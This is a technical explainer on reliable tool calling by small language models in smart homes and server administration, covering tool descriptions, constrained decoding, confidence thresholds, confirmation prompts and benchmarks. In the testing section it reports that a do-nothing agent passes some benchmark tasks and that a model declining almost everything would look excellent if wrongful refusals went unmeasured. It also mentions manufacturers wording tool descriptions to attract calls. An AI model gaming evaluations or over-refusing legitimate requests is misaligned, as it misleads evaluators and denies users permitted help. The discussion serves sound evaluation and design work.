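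  "description": "Restart one whole machine. Its services stop until it is back up, and work held only in memory is lost. Use only when the user asks for a restart. If the site is slow, use get_server_load first",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "server_name": {
        "type": "string", "enum": ["web-1", "web-2"],
        "description": "The server the user named. If they named none, ask"
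      }
    },
    "required": ["server_name"]
  }
}
```

Better descriptions take longer to process. If each of the 140 operations in a HomeBench home gained 50 tokens, the prompt would grow by 7,000 tokens, which would cause a serious delay on a cheap hub. The extra words are most useful for tools that a model could easily confuse with one another or that can do harm.

### How bad published descriptions are

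Many developers use ready-made tools instead of writing their own. They connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to language models. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, even if it runs on the same machine as the model.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 on any criterion counted as a defect. At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions. The purpose was unclear in 56%, the parameters were poorly explained in 84.3%, and the tool's limits were missing in 89.8%. Official servers from large companies did no better than volunteers' servers; the whole description of one PayPal tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice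 Link."

The 97.1% figure sounds worse than it is, because a description could fail just for lacking good examples, and Hasan and colleagues found in their tests that removing examples did no significant harm. The missing limits are more worrying, because a model can't take account of a restriction that nobody has written down.

Some tool descriptions are wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, used a language model to compare descriptions with the underlying code across 10,831 servers. They found 3,449 cases where the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 773 where it left out a side effect. About 73% of the servers had repeated tool names. In a home, two manufacturers may both call a tool `turn_on`, so the model has to work out which one controls the oven. Anthropic suggests adding a prefix or suffix to tool names for each service, but finds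 that the better choice depends on the model.

Clearer descriptions also attract more calls. When Wang and colleagues offered GPT-4o-mini several servers that did the same job, it chose the one whose description met their standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Faghih, Wang and colleagues likewise found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that editing a tool's description can drastically increase how often models choose it over competing tools. Neither result means that the model chose correctly more often. If a manufacturer worded its descriptions so that the model picked its lamp whenever somebody mentioned light, a household with lamps from two companies would have more calls sent to the wrong lamp.

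### Having a model rewrite the descriptions

Rewriting hundreds of descriptions by hand is tedious, so several groups have automated it. EasyTool is a method that has a language model shorten and clarify each description. Lee and colleagues tested a version in which each small model rewrote the descriptions for itself in one or two sentences. Results for two of the four models show the trade-off:

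| Model | Task | Original | PA-Tool names | EasyTool descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No tool fits | 43.6% | 60.6% | 64.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Similar tools | 55.0% | 65.7% | 45.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No tool fits | 83.6% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Several tools | 75.1% | 72.6% | 70.6% | 46.1% |

With both changes, the models got much better at recognising when no tool fit, but worse at choosing tools when some did. They may just have answered "none" more often. A short description can also lose the detail that separates two similar tools, and a model with 3 billion parameters may not identify which detail to keep.

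Stronger models write better tool descriptions, but the results are still mixed. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions for a test of 231 tasks, using records of real calls to add examples and limits. Success rose by a median of 5.85 points across four large models, but the median number of steps rose by 67%, and results got worse in 4 of 24 combinations of model and subject. The smallest model they tested has 80 billion parameters, so a small model could gain more or less.

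Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, did test a small model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to rewrite descriptions and another to call tools, then tried them separately and together:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, original descriptions | 37.4% | 54.1% |
| Untuned, rewritten descriptions | 40.1% | 62.1% |
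| Fine-tuned, original descriptions | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned, rewritten descriptions | 41.8% | 62.9% |

All the test tools were new to both copies. The StableToolBench tools came from the same collection as the training tools, and rewriting and fine-tuning helped about equally on them. RestBench uses film-database and Spotify tools from outside that collection. On its 157 requests, rewriting added 8 points and fine-tuning added 0.9, which is one or two requests. A device that a family buys after the model's training is similar to the RestBench tools, so the family could expect a good description to help more than training on other devices.

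The rewriter uses only the schema and doesn't run the tool. In the original schema for a service that rates how walkable an address is, one parameter's description had been copied from a film database. The rewriter inferred the proper format and the valid range for latitude, −90 to 90. But Guo and colleagues warn that it may also add ranges that the real tool doesn't have. If it gave the thermostat a maximum of 25 °C, the model might refuse a legitimate request for 26 °C.

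Rewriting descriptions from observed mistakes is safer, and one round seems to be enough. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Single Rewrite Suffices* on a Microsoft group-chat assistant with nine skills, such as searching for people or scheduling meetings. They ran labelled requests through the assistant, collected those that went to the wrong skill, and gave them to a language model with the old description to rewrite. A single rewrite gave an average F1 of 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for hand-tuned descriptions. In a timed trial on one skill, the full automated process took 3.8 minutes, while a person took two hours.

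Drafts written without such mistakes were less reliable. In a separate test with short, fixed lists of tools, they lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points compared with the developers' original text. They helped when a search first had to find the tools in a large catalogue. A home with a fixed set of devices is more like the test with short lists, so its developer should keep the existing text until test requests show what is wrong with it.

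### What wording can't do

If two tools really overlap, no description can separate them. For example, "Make it cosy in here" could reasonably call for dimming the lights or activating a scene. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues found that one warning sign of overlap is a rewritten description that works well on the requests used to write it but much worse on new ones. When tools overlap, the developer has to merge them or write a rule for choosing between them.

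A model can follow a rule in a tool's description only if it has the facts that the rule depends on. If the restart tool's description says "Do not restart web-1 while web-2 is down", the prompt must also include the current state of web-2.

A model may ignore instructions in a tool's description, as Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned model often did when a description said not to use a tool. The thermostat's `"maximum": 30` is also only text to the model, and the limit is enforced only if software blocks a higher number or rejects the call.

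## Restricting the output, refusing when unsure, and checking outside the model

Software can enforce a limit, such as a 30 °C maximum, either while the model is writing a call or afterwards. Constrained decoding enforces it during writing by removing every next token that would break the schema. This prevents malformed calls, but it can also make the model produce a call when it should have refused.

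### Blocking tokens one at a time

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out what constrained decoding adds at this point. A checking program appends each candidate token to the text so far and tests whether the result could still become a permitted output. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, and the model picks from the rest. If p(t) is the original probability of token t, and m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

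**p′(t) = m(t)p(t) / Σ m(u)p(u)**

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The prompt and the model's parameters stay the same.

Suppose the small company's schema permits only web-1 and web-2, and an employee asks for a restart of db-1. For simplicity, suppose each server name is one token, with probabilities of 0.90 for db-1, 0.06 for web-1 and 0.04 for web-2. The program blocks db-1 and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The resulting call is valid but restarts a web server the employee didn't mention. To avoid this, the schema has to include a way to refuse.

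Numbers can go wrong in a similar way. If a user asks for 35 °C and the model writes one digit at a time, it can write the 3 because 30 is permitted. It can then only write 0, so the heating is set to 30 °C and the user never learns that 35 was not allowed.

With constrained decoding, any output that the model finishes will pass the parsing and schema tests. That would be a large gain for the untuned models that Shahriar and Mastoi tested, which hardly ever wrote valid JSON. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured the effect on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the 14 tasks without constraints, and all five did so on every task with them.

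Some of those repairs also corrected the content. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and once the software forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct. But when a task required a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, and the schema accepted a single call. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote both calls, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It got full marks because the scoring only checked that the email had a body.

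How much restricting the output slows a model depends on the software. Chavan found that XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took an average of 2 to 5 seconds per schema, with a maximum of 19.5 seconds, and slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models. A home hub can prepare its schemas when a device is added, so slower generation matters more than preparation time.

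### Valid calls that are still wrong

A model that already writes valid calls gains little from constrained decoding. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), every call from the Llama and Mistral models was valid without it, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5 points.

In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters still chose the wrong function 24.5% of the time when the software permitted only the names of real functions, and a model with 7 billion did so 9.5% of the time. When allowed up to 32 tokens of reasoning before the call, the larger model always chose the right function, but 36.5% of its calls failed because of their arguments.

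Lee and colleagues also tried constrained decoding with the original tool names. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the constraint:

| Model | Choose a tool on RoTBench | Recognise that no tool fits | Choose several tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% → 65.7% | 83.6% → 60.9% | 75.1% → 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% → 78.1% | 78.3% → 78.4% | 78.3% → 83.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% → 62.9% | 43.6% → 72.3% | 79.1% → 89.5% |
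| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% → 64.8% | 53.5% → 66.2% | 78.7% → 74.3% |

The gains on RoTBench come largely from eliminating format errors. The MetaTool results, in the last two columns, are uneven. Qwen2.5-3B lost 22.7 points at recognising that no tool fits, even though "None" was a permitted answer. Llama 3.2 3B gained 28.7 points on the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that when the list of permitted answers is mostly tool names, it biases a model toward naming a tool.

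Another researcher with the same surname, Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on three sizes of Qwen3. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among ten and once without. The models either wrote freely or had to choose from the ten names and "None". These are the results in English:

| Model | Correct refusals, free | Correct refusals, restricted | Right tool, free | Right tool, restricted |
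|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

All three models chose the right tool more often but refused correctly less often. The largest model gained 59.6 points, but 53.7 of them came from stopping its answer after the first line rather than from blocking tokens, probably because longer answers mentioned several tools, which counted as wrong.

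Lee also examined 698 refusals that were wrong without the restriction and right with it. In 545 of them, the unrestricted output had contained no readable answer. He concludes that the restriction repairs the format without improving the model's judgment. The restriction didn't always reduce refusals. In Korean, the smallest model's refusals fell by only 0.5 points and the largest model's didn't fall at all. A developer who turns on constrained decoding should measure refusals separately, because overall accuracy can rise even when the model starts acting when it shouldn't.

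### How Trail chooses a command

Masood and colleagues built Trail around a decision model, which scores a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. The model is JevK5, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained for such choices. Trail handles a request in these steps:

1. It splits the request into single commands.
2. It arranges the device registry as a tree, with rooms at the top, then devices, then operations.
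3. It asks JevK5 which room the command refers to, offering the rooms in the registry and "none".
4. It offers the devices in the chosen room, then the operations of the chosen device, again with "none" each time.
5. It multiplies the probabilities of the three choices and refuses if the result is below 0.27.
6. Otherwise it works out the value, if the operation needs one.

The number in step 5 is the estimated probability that the whole path is right:

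**confidence = p(room) × p(device, given the room) × p(operation, given both)**

For "dim the living room light to 40%", JevK5 might give the living room 0.95, the light 0.98 and the brightness operation 0.90. The confidence is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84, so Trail goes ahead. Choosing in stages also shortens the lists. A home with eight rooms, six devices in each and three operations per device has 144 possible commands, but over the three stages JevK5 chooses from only 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 of the home's options.

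Ordinary code works out stated values and relative changes, and Trail refuses if the result is out of range. When a request gives no number, JevK5 picks from a few evenly spaced values and then from the numbers around that value, which is how "a bit warmer" became 26 °C.

Trail also keeps a memory of nicknames, preferred settings and recently used devices, so that it can interpret "turn it off" or "my usual brightness". With this memory, it correctly handled 75.6% of requests that depended on earlier ones, compared with 27.7% without. If a nickname matches several devices, it asks which one the user means. Before acting, it checks the command against the registry, the device's limits and the user's permissions.

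### Where Trail is strong and weak

The last column compares Trail with the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B that Masood and colleagues used as a baseline:

| Test | Trail | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar homes, all requests | 86.2% | −3.5 |
| Familiar homes, requests that state only a wish | 70.3% | −6.8 |
| Changed homes, all requests | 85.3% | 15.5 |
| Missing or unknown information about a device | 88.5% | 64.0 |
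| A relative change that may pass the limit | 99.5% | 52.5 |
| Commands in another system's notation | 91.5% | 31.5 |
| A device with an operation removed or added | 67.0% | 5.0 |
| An entirely new home | 68.5% | 1.5 |
| The same home described in another format | 85.5% | −5.5 |

Much of Trail's lead comes from ordinary code, which checks limits and copies commands from the registry, whatever notation they use. In new homes, where JevK5 has to connect everyday words with unfamiliar rooms and devices, the lead is only three requests out of 200. Trail is also weaker on "It is too bright in the kitchen", because the model can't learn what the person wants from a list of valid options.

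Trail is fine-tuned, so its results don't count against training. Masood and colleagues split their labelled requests into separate choices of room, device, operation and value, and trained JevK5 on 100,000 of them. The right answer was "none" for up to half the examples at each level of the tree. Their comparison shows that a model can learn to choose from the current registry instead of writing whole commands, but it doesn't include an untrained JevK5, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

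The 0.27 threshold is surprisingly low for a request such as "turn off the light" in the two-light home. If JevK5 gives each light's room 0.5 and is certain about the remaining choices, the confidence is 0.5 and Trail switches one of them off. It refuses only if "none" takes enough of the probability. With a share of n for "none" and an even split of the rest, refusal requires

**(1 − n)/2 < 0.27, so n > 0.46**

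If "none" gets no share of the probability, three equally likely lights would still get 0.33 each, and it would take a fourth to lower that to 0.25. Trail refused this request in Masood and colleagues' example, so its confidence there must have been below 0.27.

Trail can act when "none" scores highest, because it always continues with the best real option and decides whether to act only at the end. Suppose "none" gets 0.6 at the first step and the living room gets 0.4. If the next two choices each get 0.95, the confidence is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36, which is enough to act.

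### A threshold based on costs

Masood and colleagues set 0.27 using a set of validation requests, and it applies equally to lamps and locks. A threshold can instead depend on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a call is right, b the benefit of a right action and c the harm of a wrong one. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worthwhile when its expected benefit is larger than its expected harm:

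**pb > (1 − p)c**

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(b + c) > c, so the program should act only if

**p > c/(b + c)**

Switching the wrong lamp may be about as bad as switching the right one is good, in which case b = c and the threshold is 50%. If unlocking the door by mistake is 99 times as bad as unlocking it on request is good, the threshold is 99/(1 + 99) = 99%. A threshold of 0.27 is right when the harm is about 0.37 times the benefit. That may suit a lamp, but not a lock or an oven.

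Refusing also inconveniences the user, who has to repeat the request or get up. If that inconvenience is r, the threshold falls to (c − r)/(b + c). For the lamp, with b = c = 1 and r = 0.2, it is 40%. For someone who can't reach the front door, both b and r are much larger, and a threshold that suits most families may make the assistant useless to them.

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) derived the same rule in *MICE for CATs* and tried it on three Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. A right call earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9 and no call scored 0, which puts the confidence threshold for acting at 90%. A model's confidence was the product of the probabilities of the tokens in its call, leaving out those that only serve the format. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged −1.53 points per request and the others −0.32 and −0.58, so all three would have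 scored higher by never acting. For the smallest model, at least 1.53/9 ≈ 17% of all requests must have led to wrong calls with more than 90% confidence.

The paper's own method, MICE, reads a draft of the call from each layer of the network and measures how similar the drafts are to the final call. It then trains a small classifier to predict from these similarities whether the call is right. The best version scored between 0.013 and 0.024, barely better than never acting. On tools the classifier hadn't seen in training, the same version scored slightly below zero.

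### How well small models' confidence matches their accuracy

The cost rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that calls with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Right calls must also get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the program choose which calls to run.

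Asking a small model how sure it is doesn't work well. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, even when only 22% of the answers were right. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 47% to 58% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% expected by chance.

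Rescaling can make average confidence match average accuracy, but it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Shen looked for thresholds that would keep errors among the accepted answers below 20%, with high statistical confidence. He found one for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and none when the limit was 10%. When he applied thresholds from the science questions to questions about common misconceptions, all five models he tried exceeded the 20% limit, one of them by 30.6 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold tuned on commands for lamps will also limit errors on commands for locks.

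The evidence is mixed on whether token probabilities can show when a model is wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that the probabilities were about equally concentrated for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate the two. But *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that a confidence measure from an 8-billion-parameter Llama helped decide which questions to pass to a 70-billion-parameter one, and that calibration improved the measure. These tests used ordinary questions and programming tasks. Tool calls have received less attention, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) presents what it calls the first comprehensive comparison of confidence methods for them.

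Decision models aren't reliably calibrated either. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested six in *TypedBench*, including Jev, the commercial model that introduced the approach, and Kev, an open family. JevK5 wasn't among them, but the middle version of Kev is built on the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B. None of the six was calibrated across all questions, and the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another.

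One of their tests, which resembles the two-lamp problem, removed a fact from customer complaints so that two priority levels fitted equally well. Jev gave its top answer an average probability of 0.89. The Kev models divided the probability among the options, giving the top answer an average of 0.28 to 0.51. All of these averages are above Trail's 0.27. When no option was right, the Kev models almost always chose "none of the above" if it was available, while Jev did so only about half the time.

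Acting on poorly calibrated probabilities can give worse results than ignoring them. Sharma and colleagues set the penalty for rating a complaint too low at twice the penalty for rating it too high, then chose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Compared with always taking the most probable answer, this more than doubled Jev's penalties but cut those of the 4-billion-parameter Kev by 44%. When a missed phishing email carried the same penalty as 20 false alarms, the same rule made Jev flag 498 of 500 emails. A home system with similar settings would ask or refuse so often that the family would switch the feature off.

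Masood and colleagues checked JevK5's calibration on about 7,000 decisions it hadn't trained on and found that its probabilities needed no rescaling. This is encouraging for familiar homes but is weaker evidence about new ones, where Trail gets nearly a third of requests wrong.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

A program can enforce some limits without knowing how confident the model is or what the user meant. For example, the developer can let the assistant set the thermostat only between 18 and 24 °C, so that any other temperature has to be set on the wall dial. This limit would have stopped the jump to 26 °C, but it would also frustrate anyone who wants 26 °C, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from heating the wrong room to 21 °C.

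Frost protection should be built into the heating controls. A thermostat with frost protection turns the heating on when the room falls to a low limit, such as 5 °C, whatever the last command was. It works even if the assistant has crashed or the network is down, but not if the thermostat has lost power, as the Nests did. It uses some fuel in an empty house, and a pipe in a cold loft can freeze while the room with the thermostat is still above the limit. The limit is also far too low to keep people safe from the cold.

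For the two web servers, the function behind the tool can contain the rule:

```python
WEB_SERVERS = ["web-1", "web-2"]

def restart_server(name):
    if name not in WEB_SERVERS:
        return "refused: not a web server"
    with restart_lock:              # one restart at a time
        others = [s for s in WEB_SERVERS if s != name]
        if not all(is_healthy(s) for s in others):
            return "refused: the other server is down"
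        restart(name)
        wait_until_healthy(name, timeout=300)
```

If the model writes two restart calls at once, the second waits for the first to finish. If the first server hasn't recovered after five minutes, the program refuses to restart the second. The rule also blocks the wrong-argument call that would do the most harm here, which is restarting web-1 when web-2 has frozen. The program finds that web-2 is down and refuses, without reading the employee's message.

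If both servers freeze, however, the same rule blocks both restarts, so an administrator needs a way around it. The health check must also be current. It ignores load, so a restart can still overload the other server. AWS made similar changes to the tool involved in its 2017 S3 outage. The tool now removes servers more slowly and won't take any part of the system below its minimum capacity, but this also makes legitimate maintenance take longer.

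### Confirmation and undo

For actions that no fixed rule can judge, the program can ask the user first. This helps only if the user reads the question. Let a be the annoyance of being asked and h the share of wrong calls that the user approves anyway. Confirmation prevents the rest of the harm, so it is worthwhile if

**(1 − p)(1 − h)c > a**

Suppose a call to unlock the door is 98% likely to be right, a mistake does 100 units of harm, and asking the user to confirm causes inconvenience equal to 0.5 units. If the user catches every mistake, asking prevents an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units and is well worth it. If the user approves nine out of ten wrong calls, asking prevents only 0.2 units, less than the inconvenience it causes. If the call instead controls a lamp and a mistake does 1 unit of harm, asking prevents only 0.02 units even when the user catches every mistake.

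Reports about AI agents on computers suggest that h can be high. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run every action without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one showing a command without its effects (some reports involved both problems). These users could face hundreds of prompts in a session, far more than a household would, but a family that has to confirm every lamp command will also get used to approving without checking.

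The wording of the confirmation question also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the default settings of Manus, an AI agent, ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, which leaves the user "essentially guessing". A question such as "Unlock the front door, which is now locked?" at least tells the user what would change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings when reversal is difficult. It also notes that the coding assistants Copilot CLI and Codex separate approval of one action from approval for a whole session. A household could similarly give lasting approval for lamps but still confirm each request to unlock a door.

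An undo command avoids the question. The program saves the device's state before each call and restores it on request, which works well for a lamp or a thermostat. For deletions, it can move the data to a holding area and erase it a month later, though the data takes up storage until then. A restart can't be undone, and neither can opening a door once somebody has walked through it. Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake. When nobody is likely to notice, the program can make the change temporary, for example by turning the heating back on eight hours after an "off" command. People who want the heating off for a week then have to say so.

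### Passing hard requests to a larger model

Google suggests using a model such as Gemma 3 27B, which has 100 times as many parameters, for requests too complex for FunctionGemma. Gemma 3 27B is an open model, so a household with a powerful enough computer can run both models at home.

In *Intern-Decision* (2026), a decision model with 4 billion parameters answered 82 of 111 difficult questions correctly. When it passed the 42 questions it was least confident about to a larger model, the pair got 97 right, close to the 99 the larger model got on its own. The small model needed about 5 seconds for all 111 questions, the pair an estimated 140 and the larger model 300. Each question passed on therefore took over 3 seconds, which is acceptable for a request like "make it cosy in here" but slow for turning on a light. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) points out that a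 request passed to the larger model has to wait for both models in turn.

A small model that is confidently wrong never passes the request on, so this arrangement has the same weakness as a refusal threshold. It can also keep fewer requests local than the share of passed questions suggests. Sharma and colleagues sent about a third of one model's answers about phishing emails to Jev and closed half the accuracy gap between the two. But each email raised several questions, and nearly every email had at least one uncertain answer, so almost all the emails still went to the cloud. In a home, that would give up most of the privacy that justified a local model.

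A developer can also choose which requests to pass to the larger model by type, for example those that contain more than two commands or involve a server. Such a rule doesn't rely on the small model's confidence, but it sends some easy requests to the larger model and leaves some hard ones to the small model. If the larger model is in the cloud and the connection fails, the program should refuse these requests and display the reason, because falling back on the small model's output would remove the protection.

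## Testing a model before it is allowed to act

A developer has to know how often the model makes mistakes, and with which devices, to set a refusal threshold or decide which calls need confirmation. Published accuracy figures come from other homes, other tools and often a different version of the model, so they cannot replace a test of the actual system.

### What to put in the test

A grid like Liquid AI's helps a developer cover every kind of request. For the example home, the rows could be the nine operations and the columns six kinds of request: a plain command, the same command in everyday speech, a change from the current setting, a value out of range, wording that fits two devices, and a request for something the home doesn't have. Some of the 54 cells stay empty, since a door lock, for example, has no temperature to raise or lower, but a few requests in each of the others make a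 fair-sized test. Liquid AI also recommends testing a strong cloud model first. If that model fails many tasks, the fault is probably in the developer's code.

A program should judge success by the final state of every device, not by the model's reply. It should also examine the calls, because the final state won't show that the model unlocked a door and then locked it again. On a test based on the checks companies run on their customers, *One Step at a Time* (2026) found that an AI agent had made none of the required checks in 31% to 49% of the cases it answered correctly. A model managing servers would make the same mistake if it restarted web-1 without checking whether web-2 was running, and web-2 happened to be running.

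If an unchanged home counts as success, a model can score points by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-Bench and 6% of the shop tasks. The developer therefore needs to measure both the share of impossible requests that the model refuses and the share of possible ones that it wrongly refuses. Without the second figure, the pruned model that declined almost everything would look excellent. The test should also penalize needless questions. For clear tasks, *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) gives an agent credit only if it finishes without asking the user unnecessary questions.

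Test requests also have to stay out of training. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) trains on 10,000 HomeBench requests, holds back 2,000 others for validation, and uses the official test of 342 requests only for the final report. The validation set lets a developer compare prompts without using the test. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted the prompt to the test, even if the model never trained on the test requests.

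Keeping training and test requests separate isn't enough if both run in the same simulator. *HomeFlow* (2026), from Midea and several universities, raised Qwen3-4B's score from 30.85% to 84.60% by training it in simulated homes, close to GPT-5.5's 85.80%. The test used the same simulator, so if the simulator misrepresents how a real air conditioner behaves, the model learned the mistake and the test counted it as correct. A developer can look for such mistakes by recording calls on the real system and replaying them in the simulator. *AgentOrch* (2026) did this with simulated online services, and the simulator scored 99.32% for reproducing the calls' effects.

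### SimuHome

Most tests treat a home as a list of settings that change only when the model changes them. In a real home, a room takes time to cool and a washing machine finishes on its own. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, built a simulator that includes such changes. It has 17 types of device, modelled on Matter, an industry standard for how smart home devices communicate. Each room has a temperature, a humidity, a light level and an amount of dust in the air, which the simulator updates every tenth of a second. For temperature, it first adds the effect of any heating or cooling and then moves the result slightly towards the room's resting temperature b:

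**new T = T + α × Δt × (b − T)**

Here Δt is 0.1 seconds and α is 0.0002 per second. With the heating off, the difference between a room's temperature and b halves in about 58 minutes. Most real houses cool more slowly, but Seo and colleagues wanted a plausible pattern rather than accurate physics.

The test has 600 tasks, with 50 possible and 50 impossible requests of each of six kinds. For a scheduled action, the simulator fast-forwards to the chosen time and checks the devices. The model must also have looked up the relevant room first, so a correct guess doesn't count. Impossible requests involve a missing device, a device already at its maximum, or times that contradict each other. A language model judges whether the tested model identified the problem and explained it.

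Seo and colleagues tested 18 models, two of them fine-tuned versions of others. The table gives success rates in per cent for a selection, with possible requests before the slash and impossible ones after it:

| Model | Question about the home | Implied wish | Direct command | Action at a set time | Action after another device finishes | Two devices coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 / 12 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
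| Gemma 3 4B | 44 / 32 | 12 / 10 | 28 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 52 / 58 | 22 / 18 | 24 / 30 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 / 66 | 62 / 30 | 52 / 68 | 18 / 14 | 14 / 8 | 16 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 / 82 | 44 / 44 | 84 / 88 | 50 / 12 | 46 / 34 | 34 / 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 / 94 | 80 / 50 | 86 / 92 | 60 / 100 | 72 / 92 | 56 / 44 |

The small models failed almost all the scheduling tasks. GPT-5.1 did far better, but took an average of 79 seconds on direct commands that could be carried out. Fine-tuning Gemma on 204 of GPT-5.1's successful attempts mostly taught it to recognise impossible requests. Among direct commands, it handled 15 of the 50 impossible ones correctly, up from 4, but only 12 of the 50 possible ones, down from 14, a drop that may be due to chance.

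Seo and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-4.1, and a small model may make different ones. Of 121 failures on possible requests that called for an action, 61 involved the wrong device, a wrong command or a skipped step, such as setting a fan's speed before switching it on. Another 21 were mistakes about time. Of 154 failures on impossible requests, there were 100 in which the model didn't detect the contradiction, 95 of them in scheduling. In 50 others it detected the problem but responded badly, for example by running the living room heat pump when the kitchen had none.

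Some of the failures occurred because the simulator checked the lights before they had finished changing. GPT-4.1 often dimmed or brightened them over two or three seconds, and waiting three more seconds before the check raised its score on implied wishes from 44% to 62%. A test of real devices also has to allow time for changes to finish, and a heating test may have to wait an hour.

Scheduling is hard partly because the home's response confirms only that it accepted the plan, not that the plan will work. In tests by Seo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 repaired 7 of its 85 failed schedules when it reviewed them itself before and after they ran, and 52 when the simulator reported the failure. However, the simulator had the right answer. An ordinary program could report that the light failed to come on at 6 p.m., but not that the user had meant 7. Seo and colleagues suggest that an assistant test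 its schedule in a simulated copy of the home before committing to it.

Searches in December 2026 found no later scores on the same 600 tasks, but newer tests give some idea of progress. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) combined the simulator with pictures and recorded speech. When the speaker named the device, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the goal 81.0% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni 25.5%. People achieved it 82.1% of the time, so part of the shortfall from 100% may be due to the test itself. In *SMH-Bench*, given a full description of the home, Gemini 3.1 Pro set up 70.7% of automatic rules correctly and Qwen3.5-4B 24.0%.

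*SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a comparable test for agents that manage servers, in which they look after a running set of services while faults keep arriving and overlapping. The best score was 41.3 out of 100.

### How much a score can prove

A test samples the requests that people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that fit the result. For an observed success rate p̂ on n tasks, it is

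**(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Liquid AI's model passed 28 of 100 tasks before fine-tuning, which gives (0.28 + 0.019 ± 0.090)/1.038, or about 20% to 37%. For the 47 it passed afterwards, the interval is about 38% to 57%. The two don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

Results for a single device are much less certain. The thermostat score of 18.8% is consistent with 3 successes in 16 tasks, which gives a confidence interval of 7% to 43%. A developer who cares most about heating needs to test the model on far more than 16 heating requests.

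For a dangerous error, such as unlocking the door unasked, the hope is to see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

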